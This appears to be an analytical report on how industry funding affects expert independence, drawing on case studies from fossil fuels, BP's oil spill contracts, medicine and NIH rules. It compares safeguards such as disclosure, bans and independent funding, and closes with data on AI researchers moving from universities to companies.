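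Even a perfect measure of tone would not show whether gas companies' money influenced a centre's views or went to a centre that already thought well of gas. A centre that studies gas markets will naturally look for sponsors in the gas industry. Almond and colleagues also found that the sponsored centres wrote more positively when they mentioned companies that funded them, but a company may prefer to fund people who already like it.

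A before-and-after comparison would help, but it needs the dates of each centre's donations. Hiltner and colleagues report that the researchers asked centres for funding data and were refused. Many centres published nothing about their donors, so some of the 23 in the comparison group may also have received fossil fuel money, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. Only 23 percent of the reports from Columbia, MIT and Stanford listed their funders.

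### The universities' defence

Universities defend their independence mainly by citing the terms of their funding. MIT told Gizmodo that funders have no power to approve, reject or oversee its energy reports. Columbia says in its *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (2025) that most donations to its centre are general gifts it can spend as it chooses, and that it clearly labels the rare sponsored projects. These terms are much better than Calgary's and make it harder for a company to interfere with a report, but they don't remove the worry that a donor might not give again.

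Arun Majumdar, the dean of Stanford's sustainability school, argues that shutting oil companies out would be ineffective, according to Trellis. For instance, a university would need the companies' engineers, data and wells to test the underground storage of carbon dioxide. Exxon's own modelling is also good evidence that industry money doesn't always spoil climate research. Nearly 750 academics nevertheless signed an open letter in 2022 calling on universities to refuse fossil fuel money for climate research.

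The argument about practical help is strongest in engineering, where researchers can check results such as whether a storage site leaks. It is weaker for policy reports, which depend more on the author's judgement and often don't go through peer review. A university could accept oil money for engineering research and refuse it for policy reports.

Few universities have restricted funding from fossil fuel companies. Princeton cut ties with 90 coal and tar sands companies in 2022, and Cambridge temporarily stopped accepting fossil fuel donations in 2024. Bans are harder to agree on than selling shares, because professors bring in much of the research money themselves and can object that a ban restricts their academic freedom. *A tale of two discourses* (Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens, 2026) compared 50 news articles with 39 policy documents from 32 British and American universities, and found that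 the public argument about fossil fuel funding differs widely from the way universities govern it.

### An undisclosed board seat in Texas

A study funded by a university can still involve a conflict of interest that readers don't know about. In February 2012 the Energy Institute at the University of Texas at Austin published a study of fracking, which means pumping fluid into rock to release gas. The study found no evidence that fracking itself had polluted groundwater, and attributed contamination to problems such as surface spills. The institute stressed that the industry had not funded the work.

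The study's leader, Charles Groat, had once run the US Geological Survey. He was also a director of Plains Exploration & Production, a company that used fracking, and held about $1.6 million of its stock. The study didn't disclose this, but the Public Accountability Initiative, a watchdog group, revealed it that July. Groat replied that disclosure would have served no useful purpose because he had coordinated other people's research and had not altered their conclusions.

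The university appointed three outsiders to review the affair. They criticised the missing disclosure. They also found that some of the underlying papers were unfinished and that the summary was worded with more certainty than the papers. Groat had left the university by the time they reported in December. The institute's director resigned, and the university withdrew the study.

The reviewers did not show that the board seat had changed the findings, but readers who knew about the stock would have had reason to examine that confident summary more closely. The American Economic Association's new rules, which took effect the same year, would have required an economist writing in its journals to disclose such a seat.

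### Experts for the courtroom

Oil companies also paid experts to help with lawsuits. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages. During its appeal, the company paid a Harvard law professor to write about why such awards were inappropriate. Hiltner and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Shireen Barday, who found that company-funded law articles argued against punitive damages, while articles with university or government funding overwhelmingly defended them. Exxon's lawyers cited articles that the company had funded and did not tell the court who had paid for them. The professors may well have held these views already, but the judges still needed to know about the funding.

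In 2010 BP did almost the reverse, paying scientists under terms that kept their work private. That April its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. US law makes a polluter pay for damage to wildlife and habitats, so both BP and the government needed marine scientists to estimate that damage. Most of the people who knew the Gulf best worked at a few nearby universities.

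In July the *Press-Register*, a newspaper in Mobile, Alabama, reported that BP was offering these scientists $250 an hour. The contract barred them from publishing the research they did for BP, or discussing the data, for at least three years. BP's lawyers had tried to hire the whole marine science department at the University of South Alabama, which refused because of the secrecy. Scientists at several other Gulf universities reportedly signed.

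BP could benefit from such a contract even if it never used the scientist's work. An expert who has joined one side's legal team can't normally testify for the other side, so the government lost a potential witness each time a scientist signed. George Crozier, who ran a marine laboratory in Alabama and had been approached himself, suspected that this was the contracts' main purpose.

BP said that it did not restrict academics from speaking about scientific data, but this claim is hard to reconcile with the contract. A better defence was that both sides in a lawsuit ordinarily keep their experts' work confidential. Linda Hooper-Bui, an insect specialist at Louisiana State University, complained that scientists who joined the government's damage assessment faced secrecy too.

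### The Gulf research fund

BP had also promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill. The money went to the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, and Rita Colwell chaired its board of 20 scientists. She was a former head of the US National Science Foundation and one of the three reviewers of the Texas study.

| | BP's litigation contracts | Gulf research fund |
|---|---|---|
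| Who chose the research | BP | The board, after peer review |
| Publication | Barred for at least three years | Expected, without BP's approval |
| Data | Confidential | Public |
| Who chose the overseers | BP | BP chose half, and the Gulf states the other half |

BP paid for both kinds of research on the spill, so the differences came from the terms of the funding. Researchers with money from the fund could publish results that were bad for BP, and some did. One group found that oil from the spill weakened the hearts of young mahi-mahi and made them worse swimmers.

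BP had some influence over the fund because it picked half of the board. However, it did not design the fund entirely by choice. The White House had pressed it to involve the Gulf states, which delayed most of the grants. BP's lawyers had begun recruiting within weeks of the spill, but the first large awards to research groups came more than a year after it, in August 2011. The delay mattered because evidence such as fresh oil and dead animals soon disappears. Scientists could publish freely with the fund's money, but by then some of their colleagues had collected early samples under contracts that kept the results secret. Confidentiality agreements at frontier AI labs can create a similar problem if officials need an answer before the agreements allow anyone to give it.

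## What happens to public trust when experts' ties are known?

People usually trust experts less once they learn of a tie to industry. The loss of trust doesn't always match the risk of bias, and it partly falls on experts who have no ties. Barrios and colleagues surveyed people, telling them about researchers' conflicts of interest and measuring how their trust changed. Judging by the results, most readers would probably have wanted to know about Charles Groat's stock.

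### The survey

Barrios and colleagues analyzed answers from 1,280 American adults, 469 leading economists and 777 other economists. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings in random order. The researchers told them that the findings came from articles in highly reputable peer-reviewed journals. People first rated how much they believed a finding. They then read a disclosure, whose details varied at random, and rated on a seven-point scale how it changed their trust.

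On average, a conflict reduced trust by 28 percent. That figure depends on the researchers' decision to count "somewhat undermines my trust" as a 20 percent loss and "seriously undermines" as 50 percent. Comparisons between conflicts are more reliable because the same values apply to all of them.

| What people learned about the paper | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
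| Author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| Author had testified for a company, fee not mentioned | −20% |
| Author had testified for a company for $400,000 | −36% |
| Author was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% |
| A company nominated the author to its board two years later | −30% |
| Company that supplied the data could review the paper and control its findings | −52% |
| Company that supplied the data had waived that right | +12% |

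A fee a hundred times larger lowered trust by only seven more points. Barrios and colleagues think this fits unconscious bias better than the idea that researchers sell their conclusions. But each person saw only one amount, so nobody could compare fees. Patients may care more about the size of a payment. *Characterizing industry payments to ophthalmologists* describes a study by Hwong and colleagues in which people thought doctors who took larger payments were more dishonest.

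A funder's control over the findings damaged trust more than any fee did. When the funder gave up that control, economists' trust rose by about 20 percent, while the public's barely changed. Universities that defend oil money by saying donors can't veto reports may therefore reassure other academics more than the public.

Economists were also more forgiving of their own field. For a paper on a trading strategy whose author had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15 percent among financial economists and by 36 percent among economists who study competition between firms. For a paid witness's paper on supermarket mergers, financial economists lost more trust than competition specialists did. These groups are small. Only about 70 competition specialists took part, and the trading vignette had six versions, so the 36 percent probably comes from a dozen or so people.

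### From lost trust to lost value

The 28 percent fall understates the damage, because readers suspect that some papers are conflicted before they learn anything about the one in front of them. Barrios and colleagues correct for this with a model in which a paper's value is its power to change a reader's mind. Their own example, the research on quantitative easing by central bankers and academics, shows how it works:

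1. A reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the policy raises output. She then sees a study that finds an effect. If such studies detect a real effect 80 percent of the time and report a false one 5 percent of the time, her confidence should rise to 94 percent.
2. Suppose instead that the authors have a stake in the answer, and report an effect in half the cases where an unbiased study would have found none. Her confidence should then rise only to 63 percent.
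3. If she doesn't know who wrote the study, but knows that central bankers write 60 percent of them, she should settle in between, at 76 percent.
4. When she learns that central bankers wrote it, her confidence drops from 76 to 63 percent, a fall of 16 percent. But the study is worth a third less than an unbiased one, because that would have taken her to 94.

The survey measures only the fall in step 4. If *r* is that fall and *λ* is the share of papers with a conflict, the full loss of value is:

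*r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*))

The researchers set *r* to the survey's 28 percent and *λ* to 39 percent, the share of articles in the *American Economic Review* that they counted as potentially conflicted. The formula gives a loss of 39 percent, which they call the conflict-of-interest discount. Its match with the share of conflicted articles is a coincidence. The calculation assumes that readers know fairly accurately how common conflicts are, which is doubtful for the general public.

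### Do readers apply the discount?

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested doctors in a similar way. They approached 503 American internists, and 269 agreed to read summaries of invented trials of invented drugs, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the trial and the funder listed, which was a drug company, the National Institutes of Health or no one.

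The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they had less confidence in a trial of the same quality if a company had funded it. Barrios and colleagues report that the doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after a publicly funded one. Kesselheim's team regretted that doctors discounted even large, well-designed trials, and wrote that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding (quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). Jeffrey Drazen, who had relaxed the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s rule on authors with conflicts of interest ten years earlier, made the same complaint in an editorial called "Believe the data".

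Other doctors reacted less to disclosure. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that naming an industry funder made no difference to how credible they thought a trial was. Psychiatrists who took money from drug companies or met their sales representatives found the trial more credible than the others did, much as financial economists judged financial consultants more leniently. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence.

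The penalty also looks smaller outside experiments. Barrios and colleagues describe a study in which Leuz and colleagues examined more than 17,000 articles in seven medical journals. Articles that disclosed industry ties were 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to appear on a recommended reading list for family doctors. In two economics journals, Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between papers with conflicts of interest and those without.

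One suggested explanation is that the people who compile the reading list may be afraid of offending powerful authors. A simpler one is that survey respondents are shown the conflict and asked about it, whereas a busy reader may never look at the disclosure.

### How much distrust is warranted?

Distrust is warranted if it matches the bias a tie introduces. In the quantitative easing example, a well-informed reader should lower her trust by 16 percent. The closest case in the survey was an economist who had testified for the US government, and trust in that economist's paper fell by 14.5 percent. The closeness of the two figures is encouraging, but a trial witness is not much like a central banker, and the example treats the whole difference between central bankers' and academics' results as bias.

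Medical research allows another rough check. As described in the section on selection, if half of unsponsored studies favour a drug, about 56 percent of sponsored randomised trials and 96 percent of sponsored observational studies do. If 60 percent of the claims researchers test are true and the model's other assumptions stay the same, a sponsored randomised trial should lose about 8 percent of its value, and a sponsored observational study about 36 percent.

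In the survey, trust in a paper on an Alzheimer's drug fell by 36 percent when people learned that its author had consulted for the manufacturer. A drop that large would be reasonable for an observational study but far too large for a typical randomised trial.

The 8 percent could be too low, because it leaves out biases that sponsored and unsponsored trials share. For example, cardiologists without industry money also counted extra heartbeats instead of deaths. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* adds that readers can't see withheld data or ghostwriting, so if these problems are more common in sponsored trials, it is rational to trust those trials less, though nobody knows how much less. Doctors who distrust sponsored trials are therefore not unreasonable, but they would do better to ask whether the researchers registered the trial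 and published all its results.

### How disclosure affects the adviser

Disclosure can also change what experts say. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using jars of coins. They divided 147 students into advisers, who could examine each jar closely, and guessers, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was too high. The researchers told only some guessers about this conflict.

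| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their advice by another $4. Guessers moved further from the advice, but only by about $2.50, and that change could have been due to chance. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

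A flaw in the experiment was that students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off. In his dissertation, Cain describes a second experiment with house prices, which students estimated more accurately. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000.

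Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, when clients can punish bad advice or when a profession has strong norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own findings, but the point is good. A pain specialist who recommended opioids in the 1990s could sincerely believe the advice, and a patient had no way to prove otherwise. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and advisers with reputations at stake. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

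These results probably apply better to private advice than to published research, since a scientist who exaggerates in a paper has to get past referees and other specialists. Private advice also puts more pressure on the listener. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people who heard a disclosure trusted the advice less but felt pushed to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. A patient may lose trust in a doctor this way and still take the drug. The pressure eased when people in the experiments could decide away from the adviser.

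### The cost to independent experts

In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) followed 1,388 adults as the US government began publishing drug companies' payments to named doctors. People's trust in their own doctors fell, whether or not they knew that their doctor had received payments.

Trust fell by only 2.7 percent, according to Stanford FSI's *An unintended consequence of Open Payments database*, which adds that fewer than 5 percent of adults knew about their doctor's payments or had used the database's website. In *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians*, a survey of patients' attitudes, only 32 percent of respondents said they wanted to know about their doctor's ties. Kanter told Relias Media that news coverage concentrates on the doctors who receive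 the most, which makes people suspicious of all doctors.

Much larger changes in trust have other causes. The share of Americans who trusted doctors and hospitals fell from 72 percent in April 2020 to 40 percent in January 2024. Researchers partly blame misinformation and politics, according to *Public trust in physicians, hospitals declines in US* (Barna, 2024).

In Barrios and colleagues' model, conflicts that readers can't identify also lower the value they place on independent papers. If a paper known to be independent is worth 100 points, a conflicted one is worth 61. If 39 percent of papers are conflicted and readers can't tell which, they should value every paper at about 85, so a conflicted author gains 24 points and an independent one loses 15. If 80 percent of papers were conflicted, readers should value every paper at about 69, and independent authors would lose 31 points.

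Each expert who takes industry money therefore makes independence less valuable to those who are still independent, and gives them another reason to take the money. In a ProMarket article, Barrios and colleagues write that younger and more independent scholars bear this penalty.

Independent experts could escape the penalty by announcing that they have no ties, but only if people believe them. Kanter suggests that doctors without industry ties put up a sign in the waiting room or link to the payments website. Patients can check a doctor's claim against the government's records, but there is no such register for economists. Of the economists surveyed, 78 percent said their own disclosures had been adequate. Hardly any said the same of the whole profession without qualification, and 43 percent said its disclosures had "mostly" been adequate.

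## Which safeguards for independent expertise have worked?

Bans have done the most to cut experts' ties to companies. Research that companies had to fund but couldn't control has produced findings they would have had little reason to pay for voluntarily. Disclosure has probably reduced some small payments, but its effect on large fees is much less certain. US law requires sponsors to report the results of many clinical trials, but sponsors have posted no results for almost a third of the trials that are probably past their deadline.

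### Disclosure

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 created the US register of company payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. CMS, the Medicare agency, published the first records in September 2014 in an online database called Open Payments. Supporters hoped that publicity would discourage improper relationships and help patients make informed choices.

According to CMS's *What is the Open Payments Program?*, companies reported $14.67 billion in 17.07 million records for 2025. The long-term care doctors' association PALTmed breaks this down into $9.50 billion for research, $1.25 billion in ownership stakes and $3.92 billion in general payments, such as fees and meals. General payments rose 18 percent from $3.33 billion in 2024 (CMS, 2025). They might have risen faster without disclosure, so the increase doesn't prove that disclosure failed.

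*Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) compares Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with neighbouring states, where the national law made disclosure new. If publicity deters payments, the national law should have made more difference in the neighbouring states. The study covers meals and travel paid for by four large drug companies from 2012 to 2019. Relative to Minnesota, the number of doctors who accepted meals fell by about 885 a year in the average neighbouring state, and the companies spent about $47,000 less on those meals. The comparison with Massachusetts showed a similar fall in the number of doctors but no clear fall in spending. Travel payments did not clearly change in either comparison.

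The Massachusetts result is shaky. When Cheng and colleagues used New York as the only comparison, the fall was 6,555 doctors. The average across four neighbours was only 888, so the other three must together have gained about 3,000 doctors relative to Massachusetts. The estimates are in numbers of doctors, not percentages. Because New York has far more doctors than Massachusetts, an equal percentage fall everywhere would look like an effect of the law. Minnesota provides better evidence, because the comparison with Wisconsin, which has a similar population, still showed a fall of 1,056.

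The four companies also spent only about $81 a year on each doctor who accepted meals, compared with more than $1,800 on each who accepted travel. Consulting and speaking fees can be larger still, but Cheng and colleagues could not test them because the older records define them inconsistently. The evidence on prescribing is no firmer. Cheng and colleagues report that studies of earlier state laws disagreed, and that studies linking the national law to lower prescribing used only data from after it took effect. CMS estimates that the law costs the industry $180 million a year, about 1 percent of the payments reported for 2025.

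The database may have helped researchers more than patients, few of whom look at it. Zezza and Bachhuber used it to link payments with opioid prescribing, and *Science* traced the money that drug companies paid FDA advisers after the advisers voted.

### Prohibition

For years the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) let its scientists consult for companies if a superior approved. In 1995 its director, Harold Varmus, lifted a $25,000 annual limit on outside income and a ban on payment in company stock. *Stealth Merger* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) documented hundreds of consulting payments to senior officials and reported that the agency let more than 94 percent of its best-paid employees keep their consulting income confidential.

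An official's promise to stay out of decisions affecting a company can't work if the official doesn't know when it applies. Stephen Katz, who ran the NIH's arthritis and skin disease institute, had reported at least $476,369 in company fees over ten years, including at least $170,000 from Schering AG. He had signed a promise to stay out of decisions affecting Schering. His institute was testing a Schering drug when a patient in the trial died in 1999, but Katz said he hadn't known that Schering made it. He also said that the consulting, which NIH leaders had approved, did not influence his institute's decisions.

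The newspaper later counted at least 530 NIH scientists who had taken fees, stock or options from biomedical companies over five years, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. An expert panel recommended limits on consulting and public disclosure of payments, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Curbs on Outside Deals at NIH Urged*, but the NIH chose a ban. SSTI's *Ban on Outside Consulting with Industry Remains in Force* (2005) describes the final rules of August 2005, which barred staff from consulting for drug, biotechnology or device companies and required senior officials to sell any holding above $15,000 in such a company. With permission, staff could still teach, edit journals and treat patients.

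A survey three years later asked NIH scientists and administrators about their work before and after the ban:

| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Had any relationship with industry | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| Consulted for industry | 33.1% | 7.8% |
| Sat on a company's scientific advisory board | 31.5% | 16.0% |
| Articles published per researcher per year | 5.29 | 5.26 |

Scientists' consulting fell by three quarters after a ban, a far larger change than anyone has found from the Sunshine Act. The figures are self-reported, though, and scientists may have been reluctant to admit to consulting once it was banned.

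Thomas Stossel, a Harvard blood specialist and prominent critic of strict conflict-of-interest rules, argued that cooperation between companies and academic scientists produces useful treatments and that the rules slow it down for little benefit. When the NIH first proposed a temporary ban, Pfizer's head of research, Martin Mackay, told The Scientist that industry, universities and ultimately patients would suffer. Many NIH scientists agreed. In the same survey, 80 percent called the rules too restrictive and 77 percent thought they hindered the agency's mission.

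The steady rate of publication is evidence against the strongest version of this objection, but only for the NIH's own research. Papers published by 2008 often came from projects that began before the ban, and a count of papers measures neither their quality nor what companies lost. An NIH scientist's advice might have saved a company from a bad trial without leading to a paper. Mackay also said Pfizer would look for experts at universities instead, so the ban may have moved some industry money from government scientists to academic ones. The survey could not have detected this because it covered only NIH staff.

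The evidence on recruitment is weaker. *Federal Ethics Rules and Their Impacts* (Peña, Mineiro and Whelan, 2014) describes another survey, from 2006, which roughly 8,000 NIH employees answered. More than half of them, and more than 70 percent of the scientists, thought the rules hurt recruitment and retention. But resignations and retirements in 2005 ran at about their usual rate, according to Relias Media's *Scientists quitting NIH over conflict of interest rules*. The 2005 figures came too soon to show whether good scientists had stopped applying. Peña and colleagues found no rigorous study of how ethics rules affect the recruitment or retention of scientists anywhere in the US government.

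In interviews with 28 people, some thought that limits on later employment deter specialists most in fields with few employers, such as nuclear weapons design. A rule like Japan's ban on nuclear regulators returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power could therefore deter specialists more in a narrow field than in a broad one.

Milder bans may also help. *Physician Payments from Industry* cites three observational studies in which restrictions on contact with drug company representatives led doctors to prescribe more generic, unpromoted or recommended first-choice drugs. Journals have also shown that they can ban authors with company ties, although finding authors then takes longer.

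### Independent money

Italy takes money from drug companies without letting them choose how it is spent. Under a 2003 law, companies had to contribute 5 percent of what they spent on promotion, excluding staff costs. The rate is now 7 percent, according to *Self-certification and 7% contribution* (2025), a notice from the Italian medicines agency, AIFA. AIFA uses part of the money to fund trials that companies have little reason to run, such as comparisons between existing drugs.

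One of these trials compared two kinds of factor VIII, a clotting protein for people with haemophilia. Companies make one kind from donated blood plasma and the other with genetic engineering. Some patients develop antibodies that stop the treatment working. Among the 251 patients in the trial, this happened at almost twice the rate with the engineered kind, which is also far more expensive. Manufacturers of the engineered kind would have had little reason to pay for that comparison.

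In *Italian program for independent research on drugs* (2016), Traversa, Masiero and colleagues followed 62 of the programme's studies on rare diseases. Researchers had published 39 of them by late 2015, typically about six years after signing the contract. The paper classes four of the published studies, including the haemophilia trial, as potential breakthroughs. Traversa had helped to run the programme, so he was partly judging his own work, but the publication rate is easy to check and compares well with the rates he cites for other trials.

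GIMBE, an Italian foundation that promotes evidence-based medicine, was more critical after examining all 207 projects that AIFA funded between 2005 and 2009. Tognaccini (2016) reports in *La ricerca indipendente?* that 21 percent had stopped early, wasting about €9.5 million, and that projects took an average of 515 days to start after winning a grant. Only a quarter appeared in public trial registers, so public funding alone did not make researchers open. AIFA later made the last part of each grant conditional on publication.

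The levy also failed to provide a steady income. Grants fell from about €35 million in 2005 to less than €10 million in 2009, which AIFA blamed on companies spending less on promotion. Lower spending can't fully explain the years that followed, because about €38 million from 2010 to 2015 had never been used, according to GIMBE (2015). AIFA did not announce the winners of its 2012 call until 2016.

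The programme has since recovered. It offered €17.8 million for rare disease research in 2025, then €20 million for research on antibiotic resistance and precision medicine (AIFA, 2025). But *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* (De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues, 2026) found that non-commercial trials still made up a small and shrinking share of the country's rare disease research.

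The Health Effects Institute in the United States gets its money from two sources with opposing interests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set it up in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions, and agreed to split the cost equally. Its best-known test concerned a 1993 Harvard study of air pollution in six American cities. The death rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, was 26 percent higher than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. Industry groups attacked the research as "secret science" because it relied on confidential health records, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

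The EPA, Congress and industry all asked the Health Effects Institute to check the Harvard Six Cities Study, according to DieselNet (2009). For the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), a team led by Daniel Krewski got access to the confidential data. The team first compared a sample with the original records and recalculated the results, then tried other statistical models to see whether the link with pollution held. The audit found some missing follow-up, including 14 deaths, but adding it barely changed the results, and the team confirmed the study's 26 percent figure.

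This was a hard test, because half the institute's money came from an industry that stood to lose from the answer. The EPA also had a stake, since it relied on this kind of research for its air quality standards. But this is only one case, and the work was not finished until seven years after the original study and didn't end the political dispute. Harvard Magazine (2018) reports that Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, had revived the complaint about secret science, although a 2017 study using Medicare records had reached the same main conclusion.

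### Compelled evidence

A company finds it harder to hide an unwelcome trial if it has to register it before starting and report the results afterwards. The gap that Oostrom found between sponsored and other trials was smaller after leading journals began to require registration in 2005. A 2007 US law also required results to be posted on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the trial's completion, but it doesn't cover the earliest trials in people.

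Compliance is still patchy. FDA (2026) estimates that 29.6 percent of the trials that very probably fall under the rule have no results on the website. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, some of whom had run publicly funded trials. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the agency has sent only 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices, and has never imposed a fine.

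Reporting every result would not have prevented the mistake over heart rhythm drugs, because companies could still have measured the wrong outcome.

### Matching safeguards to the four effects

| Safeguard | Influence | Selection | Silence | Depletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | May deter small payments | Can reveal whom companies favour | Leaves secrecy agreements in place | Doesn't replace anyone |
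| Consulting ban | Removes the payments it covers | Stops companies favouring staff with fees | Prevents new secrecy agreements with consultants | Keeps current staff independent, but may deter recruits |
| Independent money | Gives experts another source of funding | Can support methods companies avoid | Can require publication | Pays for work outside industry |
| Compelled evidence | Makes selective reporting harder | Doesn't change whom companies fund | Releases results, but doesn't free people to speak | Doesn't replace anyone |

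These entries are mostly inferences from how each safeguard works, because researchers have measured payments, publications and compliance far more often than influence or selection. In the frying pan example, the manufacturer promoted the doubters without paying them, so neither a payments register nor a consulting ban would have helped. A funder that supported several methods might have helped, as long as it didn't reward scientists for output that industry had paid for.

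Depletion is the hardest of the four to reverse. Italy's levy pays for projects, and a researcher who finishes one may still need a company's money for the next. Neither evaluation of the programme counted how many people built a career without industry funding. Publishing more evidence also can't make up for a shortage of people able to judge it. In the Six Cities dispute, access to the health records was useful because the institute could also pay a skilled team to spend years checking them.

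## How many independent researchers have AI companies hired or funded?

Companies have hired a growing share of AI researchers, but the number working in universities has probably grown as well. By 2019 about two-thirds of published AI researchers in the United States worked outside universities, and in 2026 frontier labs were also hiring well-known economists, philosophers and mathematicians. This is strong evidence that companies have drawn in many researchers, but it doesn't establish that fewer independent ones remain. Most of the evidence is also about AI researchers in general, so we can learn little from it about those who work on safety.

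### US employment records

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. It linked researchers' publications to US Census Bureau records of their employers and earnings. Most earlier studies relied on publications to follow researchers, so they could not track anyone who stopped publishing after joining a company.

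| | 2001 | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers working in industry | 48% | 68% |
| AI papers from industry | 27% | 32% |
| AI patents from industry | 86% | 95% |
| Top 1% earnings in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top 1% earnings in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |

(The share of researchers is for 2019. Earnings are for 2021, in 2015 dollars.)

In this study, "industry" means any employer outside colleges and universities, including hospitals and nonprofits. Someone who tests models at METR would count as working in industry, so the 68 percent is not the share employed by AI companies.

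The number of AI researchers at universities probably grew even as industry's share rose. Akcigit and colleagues count about 7,500 AI researchers in industry in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021. If industry's share had been 48 percent throughout the first period and 68 percent throughout the second, universities would have had about 8,100 AI researchers in the first and 8,500 in the second. This rough calculation probably understates the growth, because industry's share rose throughout and so was above 48 percent for most of the first period and below 68 percent for most of the second.

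Some of that growth came from people who were not yet experts. Akcigit and colleagues think that PhD students and adjunct teachers became a larger share of the university group, which would help explain why its average pay fell 22 percent after inflation. But the median age of university AI researchers stayed at about 42, so students can't be the whole explanation.

The people who left were mostly young. By 2021, about 6.6 percent of university AI researchers under 40 were moving to industry each year, up from 4.4 percent in 2010. The rate for all ages reached 3.4 percent. Some of these moves were students taking their first jobs, as is normal after training. Others were probably a loss to universities, which will need experienced AI professors in the 2030s. After 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's chatbots, young researchers' moves to large, long-established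 companies increased, but their moves to smaller or newer employers did not.

The pay gap between industry and universities is much smaller for most researchers than for the stars. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. By contrast, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026). After inflation, that is more than 20 times as much per year as the top 1 percent figure for 2021. The census figures exclude unexercised stock options, so they understate the highest pay.

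### What happens to their papers

Researchers who join companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with similar researchers who moved between universities. This is better than a comparison with everyone who stayed, because people who change jobs may already differ from people who don't.

Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing an estimated 65 percent fewer papers a year than they would have at another university. They also obtained more than six times as many patents, although from a low base, and earned 63 percent more. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by about a third, so most had not stopped publishing altogether.

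The figures on the fall in publishing can't show whether a company prevented anyone from speaking. An engineer who spends the year improving a product may have no paper to write. Either way, outsiders have less to read. Universities still produced about two-thirds of AI papers at the end of the period, with only about a third of the researchers.

The share of university AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021, and they earned a growing part of their income from industry. The records leave out most consulting and contract work, so they probably miss many of the company ties that matter for independence.

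### The professors who moved in 2026

The census data end a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the evidence on later moves is mainly news reports about prominent people. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the most prestigious award in mathematics, and minutes later he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that since May Google and Anthropic had also hired three economists who study AI's effect on jobs: Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia.

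The same month, the technology news site The Information listed other academics who had moved that year. Zhang Yaqi's (张雅琦) Chinese summary of that report, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, names four of them. The philosopher Ben Levinstein had already decided to give up his tenured post at the University of Illinois to join Anthropic, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026).

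| University post | Academics and their new employers |
|---|---|
| On leave | Tsimerman (OpenAI), Jones and Korinek (Anthropic), Imas (Google), Rahul Jain (Google DeepMind) |
| Leaving permanently | Levinstein (Anthropic) |
| Unclear | Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li (Meta), Maissam Barkeshli (Anthropic) |

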